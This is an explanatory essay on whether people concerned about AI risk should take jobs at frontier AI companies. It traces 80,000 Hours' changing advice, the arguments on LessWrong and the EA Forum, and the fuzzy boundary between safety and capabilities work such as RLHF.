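# Career advice against working at AI labs and its effect on safety researchers' skills

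## What is the choice that this career advice is about?

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have long disagreed about whether to work for the companies that build it. Some advisers hold that such jobs speed up a dangerous technology, while others hold that people learn in them what they will later need to make it safe. The employers in question are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and which older writing calls "labs". A 2024 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, with Mistral and xAI as contenders.

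Suppose a software engineer two years out of university wants a career in reducing the risk that people lose control of very capable AI systems. The safety team at a frontier AI company turns her down, but another team there offers her a job speeding up the software that trains the company's next model. The pay is high and her colleagues would be very good. In two or three years she would know first-hand how such a model is built, and could move to safety research with skills that few other applicants have. But she would also have helped the company build a more powerful model sooner, which is what worries her.

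Offers like hers may be getting rarer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of the company's hiring while AI agents' hours grew quickly. By August 2026, interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one, and hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise.

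### Who gives the advice

An engineer in this position who looks for guidance will probably come across 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and time can help others most. Many effective altruists have concluded that AI risk is among the most pressing problems. The rationalist community, which shares many members with effective altruism, formed in the late 2000s around online essays about clear thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was also an early writer on the dangers of AI. Effective altruists debate on the EA Forum and rationalists on LessWrong, and many people post on both.

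Their advice reaches many entrants to safety research because much of the field grew up in the same places. LessWrong carries both technical safety work and arguments about what to do with one's life, so a student who goes there for the research also comes across the career advice. 80,000 Hours covers more of the path into a job. Its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* brings together free advice, job listings, a podcast and reviews of particular careers, including technical safety research, AI security and AI governance. The organisation also offers free one-to-one conversations and introductions to people in the field. A newcomer can therefore get her first reading, adviser and contact from one organisation. She may not follow its advice, particularly as its overall verdict on jobs at frontier AI companies is "it's complicated".

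### Why the choice is hard

*Capabilities work* is research or engineering that makes AI systems better at tasks. *Safety research* is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause catastrophe. Work with that aim counts as safety research even if it fails or has other effects. *Machine learning engineering* means building and running the software that trains, tests and serves AI models. An engineer can do it for a capabilities team or a safety team, often with the same tools. *Career capital* is the skills, connections and credentials that a job gives a person for later work. 80,000 Hours also includes character, because people's jobs and the people around them shape their attitudes and beliefs.

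In these terms, our engineer has been offered a machine learning engineering job that supports capabilities work, and it appeals to her because of the career capital.

In *Anonymous advice*, a collection of replies from eleven of the twenty-two experts it approached, 80,000 Hours gives two reasons why it is hard to decide whether to refuse all capabilities work. Capabilities work is intertwined with some forms of safety work, and many of the available ways to learn enough about AI to contribute to safety involve jobs that also advance capabilities.

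The learning argument depends on where the equipment and the people are. 80,000 Hours points out that a researcher inside a frontier AI company may have stronger models than anyone outside, more compute (the processing power for training and running models), better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. These advantages are a matter of degree and can change. 80,000 Hours also notes in the same review that government institutes, nonprofit research organisations and academic groups now offer many more ways into the field than before.

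Safety and capabilities work overlap, so the engineer can spend a year on a project without being sure which of the two she has been doing. This makes her choice harder than the learning argument alone would, with its ordinary trade of some harm now for more useful work later. In that trade, she might misjudge the size of the harm or the benefit, but she would know which work was harmful and which was useful.

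### The jobs inside a frontier AI company

"Working at an AI lab" can mean very different jobs. Safety researchers look for ways to make models do what people intend, study what happens inside them (a field called interpretability), and work out how a model might cause serious harm. Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. Policy staff design the rules under which the company tests and releases its systems, or work on what governments should require. 80,000 Hours groups these as roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, and says that people in them can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall.

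In its judgment, the vast majority of jobs are of other kinds, and their main effect is to make the company more successful and bring about very powerful AI sooner. This effect is usually called *acceleration*. People who train models produce it directly, by making the models larger or by improving their design, their data or the hardware they run on. Product engineers, who build applications on top of a finished model, mostly produce it indirectly, through revenue and investment that pay for the next one, as do people in sales, marketing and communications. The indirect effect can still be large. One expert whom 80,000 Hours surveyed singled out fundraising for a lab, and publicity that creates hype around its results, as jobs that greatly boost capabilities while giving a person few skills that a safety project could use.

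Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many people do each kind of work, but their vacancies are public, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, has counted them. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the roles open in early March 2026 and compared some categories' shares of the total with those a year earlier.

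| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI (part of the sales figure), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson counted job postings, not staff. A single advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and a team with many openings may be large or may not exist yet. They also give no separate share for safety, security or policy, so their count doesn't show how many safety jobs there are for each capabilities job. It does show that sales had become the largest category of vacancy at both companies, and a good part of it was technical. An engineer offered a non-safety job today may therefore well be offered one as a "forward deployed engineer", who fits a finished model into a customer's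 business. That job has the name and salary of a frontier AI company, but it may give her little frontier-relevant expertise, meaning practical knowledge of how people train, adjust and test the largest models.

Compute gives a second rough gauge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking, among other things, how the company divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. This doesn't mean that 6% of its researchers work on safety, since a safety researcher may need far less compute than a colleague who is training a new model. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counted as safety work.

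### Where safety work ends and capabilities work begins

The standard example of the problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of its training, can continue a text but is not much of an assistant. Given a question, it may produce three more questions. To change this, engineers have the model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. From many such choices they train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

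1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The engineers then let the language model produce answers by trial and error, with the score as its reward, and adjust its weights to favour answers that score well. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

The same procedure can serve safety or capabilities. If the people comparing answers prefer a refusal over instructions for making a weapon, the model will refuse more often, and if they prefer clear explanations, it will explain more clearly. 80,000 Hours describes RLHF as a widely accepted technique for alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) that helps control models, but says it has also arguably sped up the whole field of AI. These effects go together because a model that does what its users want is safer in one respect, and more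 people will pay for it and build on it. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money into AI.

People disagree about how much RLHF accelerates AI development. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours granted that aligning a language model makes it more useful, and so can count as capabilities work, but argued that it does not much improve the underlying model's understanding of the world, which is what many researchers think drives the danger. In its 2024 revision, 80,000 Hours similarly reported that jobs working on models after pretraining were generally thought to contribute less to acceleration than jobs making models bigger, though they still helped to attract investment.

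That view is now dated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists what models now acquire in the reinforcement learning stage, from solving science problems and writing code to being helpful, honest and harmless. For code and science, the reward often comes from an automatic check rather than a human rater, but much of the machinery is the same, so an engineer who makes it faster does so for all of these purposes. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic advertising several roles in building the simulated tasks on which models practise new abilities, and OpenAI looking for researchers to develop further methods of this kind. An applicant therefore can't learn much about how far her work would accelerate capabilities from a job title that includes "post-training" or "reinforcement learning".

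RLHF is one of several kinds of research that plausibly advance safety and capabilities together. Another expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours gave interpretability, robustness, the alignment of present-day models and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as examples. The expert said that people in the field had considered some of this work peripheral to the most extreme risks several years earlier, and expected more areas that look like capabilities work today to be seen as relevant to those risks later. On this view, even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it hides signs of a deeper problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. I accept the first point, but the second depends on how companies decide on releases, and will be truer of some than of others.

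For most of this question's history, people answered it according to their own conscience. In November 2026, Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* set out to classify the uses of compute inside AI companies, so that laws or voluntary commitments could limit the compute used to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield wanted a definition under which cutting the compute spent on "capabilities activities" would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabeled or rearranged their work to escape the limit. They also wanted reasonable experts to largely agree on how to apply the definition, even where they disagree about how useful an activity is.

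Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities, meets all three requirements. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies spend the remaining compute on safety and keeps models available to outsiders, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capabilities total, but concede that a stricter version without these exemptions might be easier to apply. They do not claim to have found the true boundary, which they think is too fuzzy for any such classification to capture. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than exempt work that accelerates capabilities, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

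Dean and Larsen (2026) put the rule more bluntly in a companion proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They count compute as capabilities compute if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also benefits safety. They too say that a crisp definition is hard to give. Under their rule, RLHF on a frontier model would presumably count as capabilities work, whatever the intent behind it.

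A rule like this suits a regulator better than a job-seeker. If an auditor wrongly classes a harmless project as capabilities work, the company has somewhat less compute for harmless projects. An engineer who sorted job offers this way would turn down nearly harmless work and lose whatever she would have learned from it. She would also fail to count fundraising and publicity as capabilities work, because they use hardly any compute. The expert who defended RLHF in the survey by 80,000 Hours thought it was hard to tell at a glance from the label "capabilities" whether a project is good or bad. The expert proposed looking at particular effects instead, above all whether the work eases what most limits progress towards general AI, such as the cost of training large models. By that test, the offer to make training software run faster is a fairly clear case of acceleration, and a job collecting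 human feedback is a much less clear one.

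## What has 80,000 Hours advised, and how has its advice changed?

Since June 2023, 80,000 Hours' verdict on working at frontier AI companies has been "it's complicated". It has never told readers to avoid these companies altogether, but in 2024 it became much stricter about jobs unrelated to safety, which are most of the jobs there.

The organisation was pointing people towards AI long before that. Benjamin Todd co-founded it and ran it for about ten years. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled writing a short call to arms in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Todd thought that more breakthroughs would follow while hardly anyone was working on the risks. In 2018, 80,000 Hours published Catherine Olsson's guide to machine learning engineering for safety. According to its archive, it then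 released a podcast episode with the researcher Chris Olah about working at top AI labs without an undergraduate degree. It published a career review of software engineering in 2022.

### The 2023 review

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours gathered its advice about AI labs into one review. It noted that it already suggested jobs at the labs in many of its career reviews, as a step towards technical safety or governance work. It was enthusiastic about what a newcomer could learn. For someone early in their career, it thought career capital was probably the biggest effect of working at a leading lab and generally mattered more than the direct impact of the work. It said a beginner would probably not be having much impact "at all, whether for good or for bad".

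It was more worried about acceleration. It guessed that slower progress would be better, other things being equal, because society would have longer to prepare. But it also gave reasons why faster progress might sometimes help. A careful company that moves quickly may keep less careful ones from entering the field. Faster progress might also avoid a "hardware overhang". If AI research slows down while the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing, whoever resumes the research can suddenly use far more computing power than before. Progress might then come in a rush, just when people would most want time to study each new system.

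80,000 Hours concluded that broadly advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful", but that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. These statements are compatible if most junior jobs don't broadly advance capabilities. To help readers tell which jobs do, it gave a short list of work to avoid unless they felt "awesome" about the lab being a force for good. The technical work on the list was making the training of very large models more efficient. Engineers can do this by improving a model's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training) or the hardware, or by storing numbers with fewer digits so that each calculation takes less computing power. The list also included marketing, commercialisation and fundraising.

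The engineer from the previous section, who was offered a job speeding up the software that trains the next model, would have found that job on that list. A junior job making a finished model more helpful probably wouldn't have been on it, because 80,000 Hours thought that much of the work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous.

In a separate article, 80,000 Hours had asked whether a person may take a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good. It was unsure how capabilities jobs fitted that article's framework. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities, but added that it could easily change its mind.

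It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the top labs and described all three as "reasonably inclined towards safety", but did not recommend one over the others. When a reader on the EA Forum asked for more opinionated guidance on which lab to pick, the reply was that 80,000 Hours had no confident view yet, but that one would be useful.

### The 2024 revision

The advice hardly changed for almost a year. By May 2024, the review had become *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, which replaced "lab" with "company" in most places but kept the substance the same. It still described OpenAI as reasonably inclined towards safety. That month, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the review properly because the events of the past year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. It published the new version in August.

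| | June 2023 | August 2024 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "It's complicated" | "It's complicated" |
| Basis | Two surveys of experts | Three surveys of experts |
| Non-safety jobs | Avoid a short list of jobs unless you feel "awesome" about the company; many junior capabilities jobs do no harm | Avoid nearly all of them, from model training to HR, on the same condition |
| Career capital | Excellent, and usually more important than direct impact early on | Among the best available, and sometimes more important than direct impact early on, but with several drawbacks |
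| Acceleration | Broadly advancing capabilities is "probably harmful" | Don't do work that has acceleration as a primary effect; a reasonable rule, with exceptions |
| Leading companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with no ranking | The same three and Meta, with specific concerns about OpenAI and Meta |

The change that matters most to an engineer is in the row on non-safety jobs. 80,000 Hours listed some jobs to avoid in 2023 and left the others open. In August 2024 it instead listed the jobs worth taking, which were those aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, and advised against nearly all the others. Our engineer got much the same answer from both versions, but her friend got a different one. In 2023 the friend could have read that her junior job was quite likely harmless, whereas the 2024 version listed product work and research on more powerful models among the roles to avoid.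 If the written advice put people off engineering jobs in general, it can't have done so before August 2024.

The stricter advice rested on the argument that nearly every job at a frontier AI company helps speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours called this argument "very powerful".

It also disputed *replaceability*, the argument that a job's harm doesn't count because someone else would have done the work anyway. It replied that being offered a job is some evidence that you would do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so hiring one more means more work gets done. This reply weakens the 2023 claim that beginners have hardly any impact, since a company that pays a beginner very well presumably expects her work to make some difference. The revised review claimed only that a junior employee's impact was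 likely "much lower" than it would be later.

80,000 Hours still thought highly of the career capital, but it now listed drawbacks. Governments and independent evaluators value independence, so they may hesitate to hire someone from a frontier AI company, especially someone who still owns shares in it. The high pay can also make it hard to leave. In 2023 80,000 Hours had listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security as an advantage of working there, but in 2024 it advised that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

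80,000 Hours also changed its view of who is suited to working at these companies. The 2023 review suggested that people would have a better time there if they were pragmatic and comfortable with morally ambiguous decisions. In the revision, it looked for people who are vigilant and inclined to question the impact of their own work.

80,000 Hours became more forthcoming about which company to choose. It described concerns about OpenAI, including the failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 and the departure of senior safety staff in 2024. It noted that Meta, unlike the other three, had not expressed concern about catastrophic risks. It also referred readers to AI Lab Watch, a site that scored the companies on their public behaviour and gave Anthropic the highest mark.

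### The position today

80,000 Hours has since made only small edits, such as updating its account of OpenAI's restructuring. In September 2026, it still dated the last substantial update to August 2024.

The central rule of thumb is not to do work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", which roughly means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because a job can have more than one primary effect, the rule taken alone could count against some alignment research, such as the work on RLHF. 80,000 Hours therefore calls the rule "pretty reasonable" and applicable in many cases, but not always decisive. It guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it accelerates the field.

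80,000 Hours advises avoiding jobs that are not aimed at reducing risk unless you trust a company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about them being a force for good. Every version of the advice has used that word. The standard is high but subjective, so an engineer who admires a company can meet it easily, especially if she relies on its employees' opinions. 80,000 Hours warns that employees are mostly honest about the good they think they are doing, but that they work there partly because they believe in the company's decisions. It suggests giving more weight to costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, than to statements.

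In a footnote, 80,000 Hours addresses cases where someone like our engineer doesn't trust the company that much and wants the job only for what she would learn. It quotes an anonymous expert from its earlier survey, who argued that one more person adds very little to a field with billions of dollars behind it, while the skills and connections could add a lot to safety. 80,000 Hours is "wary" of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends that they try hard to find another way, such as building the same career capital somewhere else. But it doesn't reject the argument in every case, because it thinks such arguments have some merit and that ruling out all harm as part of a plan to do more good is "too extreme and dogmatic". It has no general or final guidance, and advises people in this position to think very carefully and talk to others.

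This advice is more discouraging than in 2023, when the organisation guessed that it was right to recommend such jobs sometimes, but it is not a ban. An engineer who reads only the main text will probably turn down an offer, though she may decide that she is an exception if she also reads the footnote.

The "somewhere else" includes nonprofits, government institutes, universities, and companies that build AI products without pushing the technology towards transformative AI. 80,000 Hours says that she could gain machine learning skills at one of these companies, and other relevant skills at a bootcamp or as a software engineer at a large technology firm. It doesn't claim that these places teach everything a frontier AI company does. It says that for many people, the career capital from a frontier company is among the best they can get for safety work, even with the drawbacks.

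80,000 Hours has heard of companies that, during the application process, suggest other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. This is much like the case of our engineer, who wanted to join the safety team and got an offer from another one. 80,000 Hours advises people to notice when this happens, and to notice if the company later changes their role so that it no longer has the effect they wanted.

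The review still introduces the leading companies "as of summer 2024", so its picture of the industry is now more than two years old. 80,000 Hours has returned to the subject elsewhere, most recently in an October 2026 podcast episode by Rob Wiblin titled "It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work".

### The conflicts of interest it discloses

80,000 Hours runs on donations, and its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In the part of the review about how a company might be a force for good, 80,000 Hours links to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risks, and it discloses the funder's connection to the companies in a footnote to that link. In May 2024 it disclosed only that Karnofsky had co-founded its largest funder. By March 2026 it had added that he is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and a former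 OpenAI employee, who owns equity in both companies.

In March 2026, the footnote mentioned Karnofsky's connection to Anthropic by marriage, but not that he had worked there for over a year. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that he had joined the company's technical staff the month before and was working on its "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for managing the risks of more capable models. 80,000 Hours cites this policy as an example of a company leading the industry towards safer practice, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew up similar frameworks afterwards.

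80,000 Hours took a harder line on the companies in 2024 despite these ties. The ties matter most for its exception for companies the reader trusts, because Anthropic comes out best of the companies it discusses. Readers who plan to rely on that exception should probably look for evidence about Anthropic from people with no connection to it. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to investigate the companies themselves.

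### The job board

80,000 Hours also guides people through its job board, where a reader can find a job and apply without opening the review. In an EA Forum post on 3 July 2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) asked it to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies. Raemon would also have liked Anthropic's removed, but thought the case for that was less clear.

The request rested partly on OpenAI's recent conduct, such as its failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised, and partly on who uses a job board. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need to keep their own judgment under heavy social pressure and distinguish useful safety research from work that mostly improves the product. Raemon later guessed that only about one effective altruist in two hundred was worth considering, and that such people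 get most of their job leads elsewhere. Raemon saw the career review differently because it at least set out the considerations, but still disagreed with it and thought its favorable comments about OpenAI were out of date.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that it existed to show people where they could work on important problems or build career capital, and that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. Barnes too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, and about a month earlier had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models, so someone should be guarding them.

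Raemon did not pursue the point about security jobs, but asked how 80,000 Hours would recognise a job that was called "alignment" and was really capabilities work. A current vacancy for an alignment researcher asked for someone to write fast training code and run experiments, and Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that the job was closer to capabilities work. Barnes preferred to judge by the team's stated purpose. 80,000 Hours already left out some OpenAI jobs that it doubted were about safety, and Barnes would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if the company rewrote its goal to put less weight on safety. Raemon objected that this meant trusting a company that had just broken a promise to its own safety researchers. The objection seems fair when applied to stated goals, but much weaker when applied to published research, which outsiders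 can check.

Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked who would be good enough for a safety job at OpenAI but need a job board to find it. Jeff Kaufman, who was less worried about the listings, agreed that there might be no such person and concluded that the listings did little good or harm. He would change his mind if many of the board's users turned out to be newcomers who took every listing as a recommendation, but nobody in the exchange had figures on that.

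On 8 August Barnes reported that 80,000 Hours had reworded the notices on its listings for all three frontier companies. In OpenAI's notice, it now wrote that it would "post" specific positions there, rather than "recommend" them, and it added a sentence about the company's treatment of employees. In all three notices, it replaced "considerations" about working at such a company with "concerns about doing harm". The safety and security jobs stayed on the board. Raemon called the new wording an improvement, and Barnes suspected that the two of them still disagreed on important things. Anthropic's listings had drawn less attention. In July the commenter Remmelt, who had first complained to 80,000 Hours privately fourteen months earlier, counted 33 of them.

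By July 2026 the board had about a thousand postings, Todd told the SuperDataScience podcast. That month its manager announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would no longer post mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. The manager argued that transformative AI might well arrive within five years and that experienced people could do more good by working on it. About 88% of the board's users since its first turn towards AI in 2025 had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI.

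The announcement was relevant to career capital, though it contained no new rule for frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours kept the junior jobs in those other fields because people can learn skills in them that are useful in AI work. For example, many charities close to effective altruism expect their staff to put numbers on their uncertainty. So in 2026 the organisation was still willing to recommend one job to a beginner as preparation for another, provided that the first did no harm.

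### Benjamin Todd's advice in 2026

Todd published a rewritten edition of his book, also called *80,000 Hours*, in May 2026, and talked about frontier AI companies in interviews. When asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether people should join these companies, he too began with "it's complicated".

He thought the companies were some of the best places in the world for research on alignment, or on keeping control of AI systems that may not be aligned. They have strong teams and can build findings into their products, whereas nobody may put an outsider's good idea into practice. He also pointed to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped pioneer research on control, as proof that people can do such work outside the companies. His main reason against joining was the same as the review's, that an employee may be speeding up AI. He left each person to judge how much that should count. He would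 not entirely rule out joining a more safety-conscious company to help it win.

Todd thinks much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. People who find it very likely, and see no hope in alignment research, want an indefinite pause and regard work at the companies as useless or worse. Others think that nobody can stop AI but that humanity will probably come through, so they want to improve the odds from wherever they can, often from inside the companies. This describes the debate about safety jobs quite well. It helps our engineer less, because she could hold either view and still not know whether what she learned would justify two years of making training faster.

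Todd was most pointed about motives. He said people who conclude that the most impactful job is a well-paid one at a famous company everyone is talking about should question that conclusion, because it is very convenient. He wanted them to have a concrete strategy and to know why they could only carry it out at that company. He thought most people should work where they agree with the mission, since those who don't tend to leave within a couple of years. To avoid gradually lowering their standards, they could write down in advance what would make them reconsider and give the list to friends who are willing to call them out.

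Todd also revised the advice on career capital. The sooner the most important years for AI arrive, the less time people have to use what they have learned. But he argued that learning can still be worthwhile, because someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for that year in roughly four or five years. He concluded that even a person with a five-year horizon should spend time on such learning.

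The arithmetic is slightly less favourable than that. Suppose that her work will matter for *T* years, that she spends the first *t* of them only learning, and that she is then more productive by a fraction *g*. She comes out ahead if

(*T* − *t*)(1 + *g*) > *T*, which means *g* > *t* / (*T* − *t*).

If she has five years in total and spends one learning, she needs a gain of more than 25% for the learning to be worthwhile, so Todd's 20% falls slightly short. He added that many people can gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning. If she spends two of the five years learning, as our engineer might, she needs a gain of more than about 67%. If she has ten years, two years of learning are worthwhile at any gain above 25%. These figures don't include any harm she does in the meantime.

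The answer therefore depends heavily on how long she thinks she has before transformative AI arrives. On an 80,000 Hours podcast later that month, Todd said that a new graduate can do little if it arrives in three years, but might have ten or a hundred times as much influence after a decade of working her way up in government. He thought younger people should generally plan for somewhat slower scenarios, in which they have time to become useful. He also thought some people could move into AI safety within months by taking a short course, talking to people in the field and applying for fellowships.

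## What have writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum advised?

Advice on the two forums varies much more widely than advice from 80,000 Hours. Some writers would tell our engineer to refuse every job at a frontier AI company, including the safety job she first applied for. Others would tell her to take a capabilities job and learn what she can. Neither forum has an official position, so a post and its comments may give opposite advice.

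### Against capabilities jobs

In April 2022, Sebastian Becker's *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs* listed 115 openings for software engineers, data scientists and similar staff. Becker counted every job on the 80,000 Hours board as aligned with effective altruism. Niel Bowerman, who led the board, explained in a comment on 29 April that some of these jobs, including ones on AI capabilities, were listed mainly to help people build career capital. Bowerman was "keen" for people to take them so that they could later do more to make powerful AI go well.

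The next day Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, asked readers not to work in capabilities research at all. He particularly warned them against joining companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and named OpenAI and DeepMind. "There are few jobs that cause as much harm", he wrote. He knew the argument that employees can make such companies safer, but had heard only bad reports about people who had tried this in non-safety jobs. When another commenter asked about the safety teams, he said his warning didn't apply to DeepMind's. He thought it had applied to part of OpenAI's, most of which had since left for Anthropic.

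A commenter, michaelchen, then asked Bowerman about Habryka's warning and suggested that the job board label the jobs it listed only for career capital. By May 2023 the board had a filter to exclude "career development" roles. So in 2022, at least, the person in charge of the job board was encouraging some people to take capabilities jobs.

Rob Bensinger made a fuller case against them in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022). He was paraphrasing Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. Soares wanted everyone to stop moving towards AGI until people understood alignment better. He couldn't make that happen, but he thought that each person who held back gave humanity a little more time, whatever everyone else did.

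Soares granted that stronger models would teach researchers something about alignment, and that some of the work would have to wait for AGI itself. But he thought researchers already had plenty of systems to study and understood them poorly. He also thought capabilities progress mainly helps with research that many people can do in parallel, while alignment was short of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Extra staff can't speed up serial research much. If the work needs fifteen years, an engineer who brings AGI forward by one year can't make up for the lost year by joining the effort later, however skilled she has become.

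The LessWrong user 307th doubted that this serial research could be done separately from capabilities work. One of Soares's examples was building a theory of how minds work, which to 307th seemed "inextricably bound up with capability work" because theorists can't find their mistakes without building something. Much of the disagreement about jobs at AI labs comes from this dispute about research. If good alignment research needs little contact with the newest models, an engineer gives up little by staying away from the companies that have them.

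In May 2023 Soares published a shorter appeal, *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, addressed to people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He explained in the comments that he was not asking people to avoid every action that might advance capabilities, and that his request did not cover alignment researchers whose work does so as a side effect. One commenter thought these qualifications gave people an easy excuse to continue, but that the post would still do some good. Our engineer falls between the two groups. She would be pushing the frontier directly, but in order to learn, and she would not yet be doing alignment work that could excuse it.

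Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that he felt "very, very strongly" that the organisation's guidelines on working at AI labs were wrong. He did not object to people joining a company to do safety work, provided they had checked that the work was real and would not end up as capabilities work. But he said that taking a job at OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital, while building the thing that causes the danger, was "very clearly the thing to not do". He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were advancing the frontier in dangerous ways, and said there were plenty of other places to get experience with AI. He didn't think the people doing this work were bad, since they presumably saw the risks differently. For anyone who saw the risks as he did, he called the position "indefensible and insane".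 His interviewer replied that 80,000 Hours' view was "it's complicated".

80,000 Hours' revised review came much closer to Mowshowitz's view of non-safety jobs. A reader quoted him in a comment below it on the EA Forum, adding that applicants should look at the particular project, since a "safety team" may be doing capabilities work. Another commenter thought this was the wrong test, arguing that honest models are also more useful, so nearly all good safety work advances capabilities a little. This commenter would instead ask how much the work advances capabilities relative to safety. The first commenter then proposed keeping the results of safety research from the frontier companies. The second replied that the research can't make a difference unless the companies use it.

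Several promising software engineers asked Joe Rogero whether to work at a frontier AI company, and Rogero wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that the answer was no for all of them. Rogero thinks these companies mainly produce research that speeds up the arrival of superhuman AI, and that none of them is on track to align it.

Rogero once accepted that a frontier company is the best place to learn machine learning, until a coworker pointed out how hard it is to get hired at one. Someone hired there to do machine learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere. This argument seems right for researchers but weaker for our engineer, who was offered the job for her software skills and may never have trained a large model. Rogero also thought the companies were poor places to learn because they had chaotic teams, high turnover and little mentoring, but gave no figures on turnover or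 mentoring. For people who already had machine learning skills, Rogero suggested organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced models without trying to build AGI.

### Against safety jobs as well

Rogero's "no" included safety jobs, on the grounds that most safety work inside the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" and does not address the hard problems. Remmelt Ellen had already argued in early 2024, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, that such jobs do harm on average. Ellen thought that safety researchers could not catch up while other engineers kept making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Ellen also argued that the researchers' methods for inspecting and aligning models help the company sell products, and that their research into dangerous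 capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Ellen expected competition to push the companies further towards commerce, as had happened when DeepMind merged with Google Brain and OpenAI partnered with Microsoft.

Benjamin Hilton replied on behalf of 80,000 Hours that it disagreed about safety research. Hilton wrote that a job at a lab could be the best next step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". Some months later, the organisation advised against nearly all of those roles.

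In a related discussion, a commenter asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen would welcome employees who narrowed what the models are for, as engineers do with other dangerous machines, but thought the companies' leaders would not allow it. Failing that, Ellen wanted researchers to avoid jobs that were close to "ceremonial". The commenter thought even those jobs had some use, because safety researchers can keep track of what the company is doing, talk to capabilities researchers every day, and be in place if the company's politics change. They can also blow the whistle, which outsiders can't. Ellen conceded that if some employees did expose bad practice, safety researchers inside the companies might do more good than harm. Rogero was more doubtful about whistleblowing, because companies will probably reserve their most sensitive information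 for senior staff, and an employee can usually blow the whistle only once.

Commenters on Soares's *Request* had debated Ellen's claim that safety research feeds capabilities the year before she made it. One argued that interpretability tools were bound to speed up capabilities work, since engineers make faster progress when they can see what a system is doing. Another asked for an example of a major advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced, and thought the research had so far been close to harmless. A third offered Hyena Hierarchy, a model design intended to handle much longer texts, whose paper cites interpretability research by Anthropic. The citation shows that the designers had read the research, but not that it decisively influenced their design.

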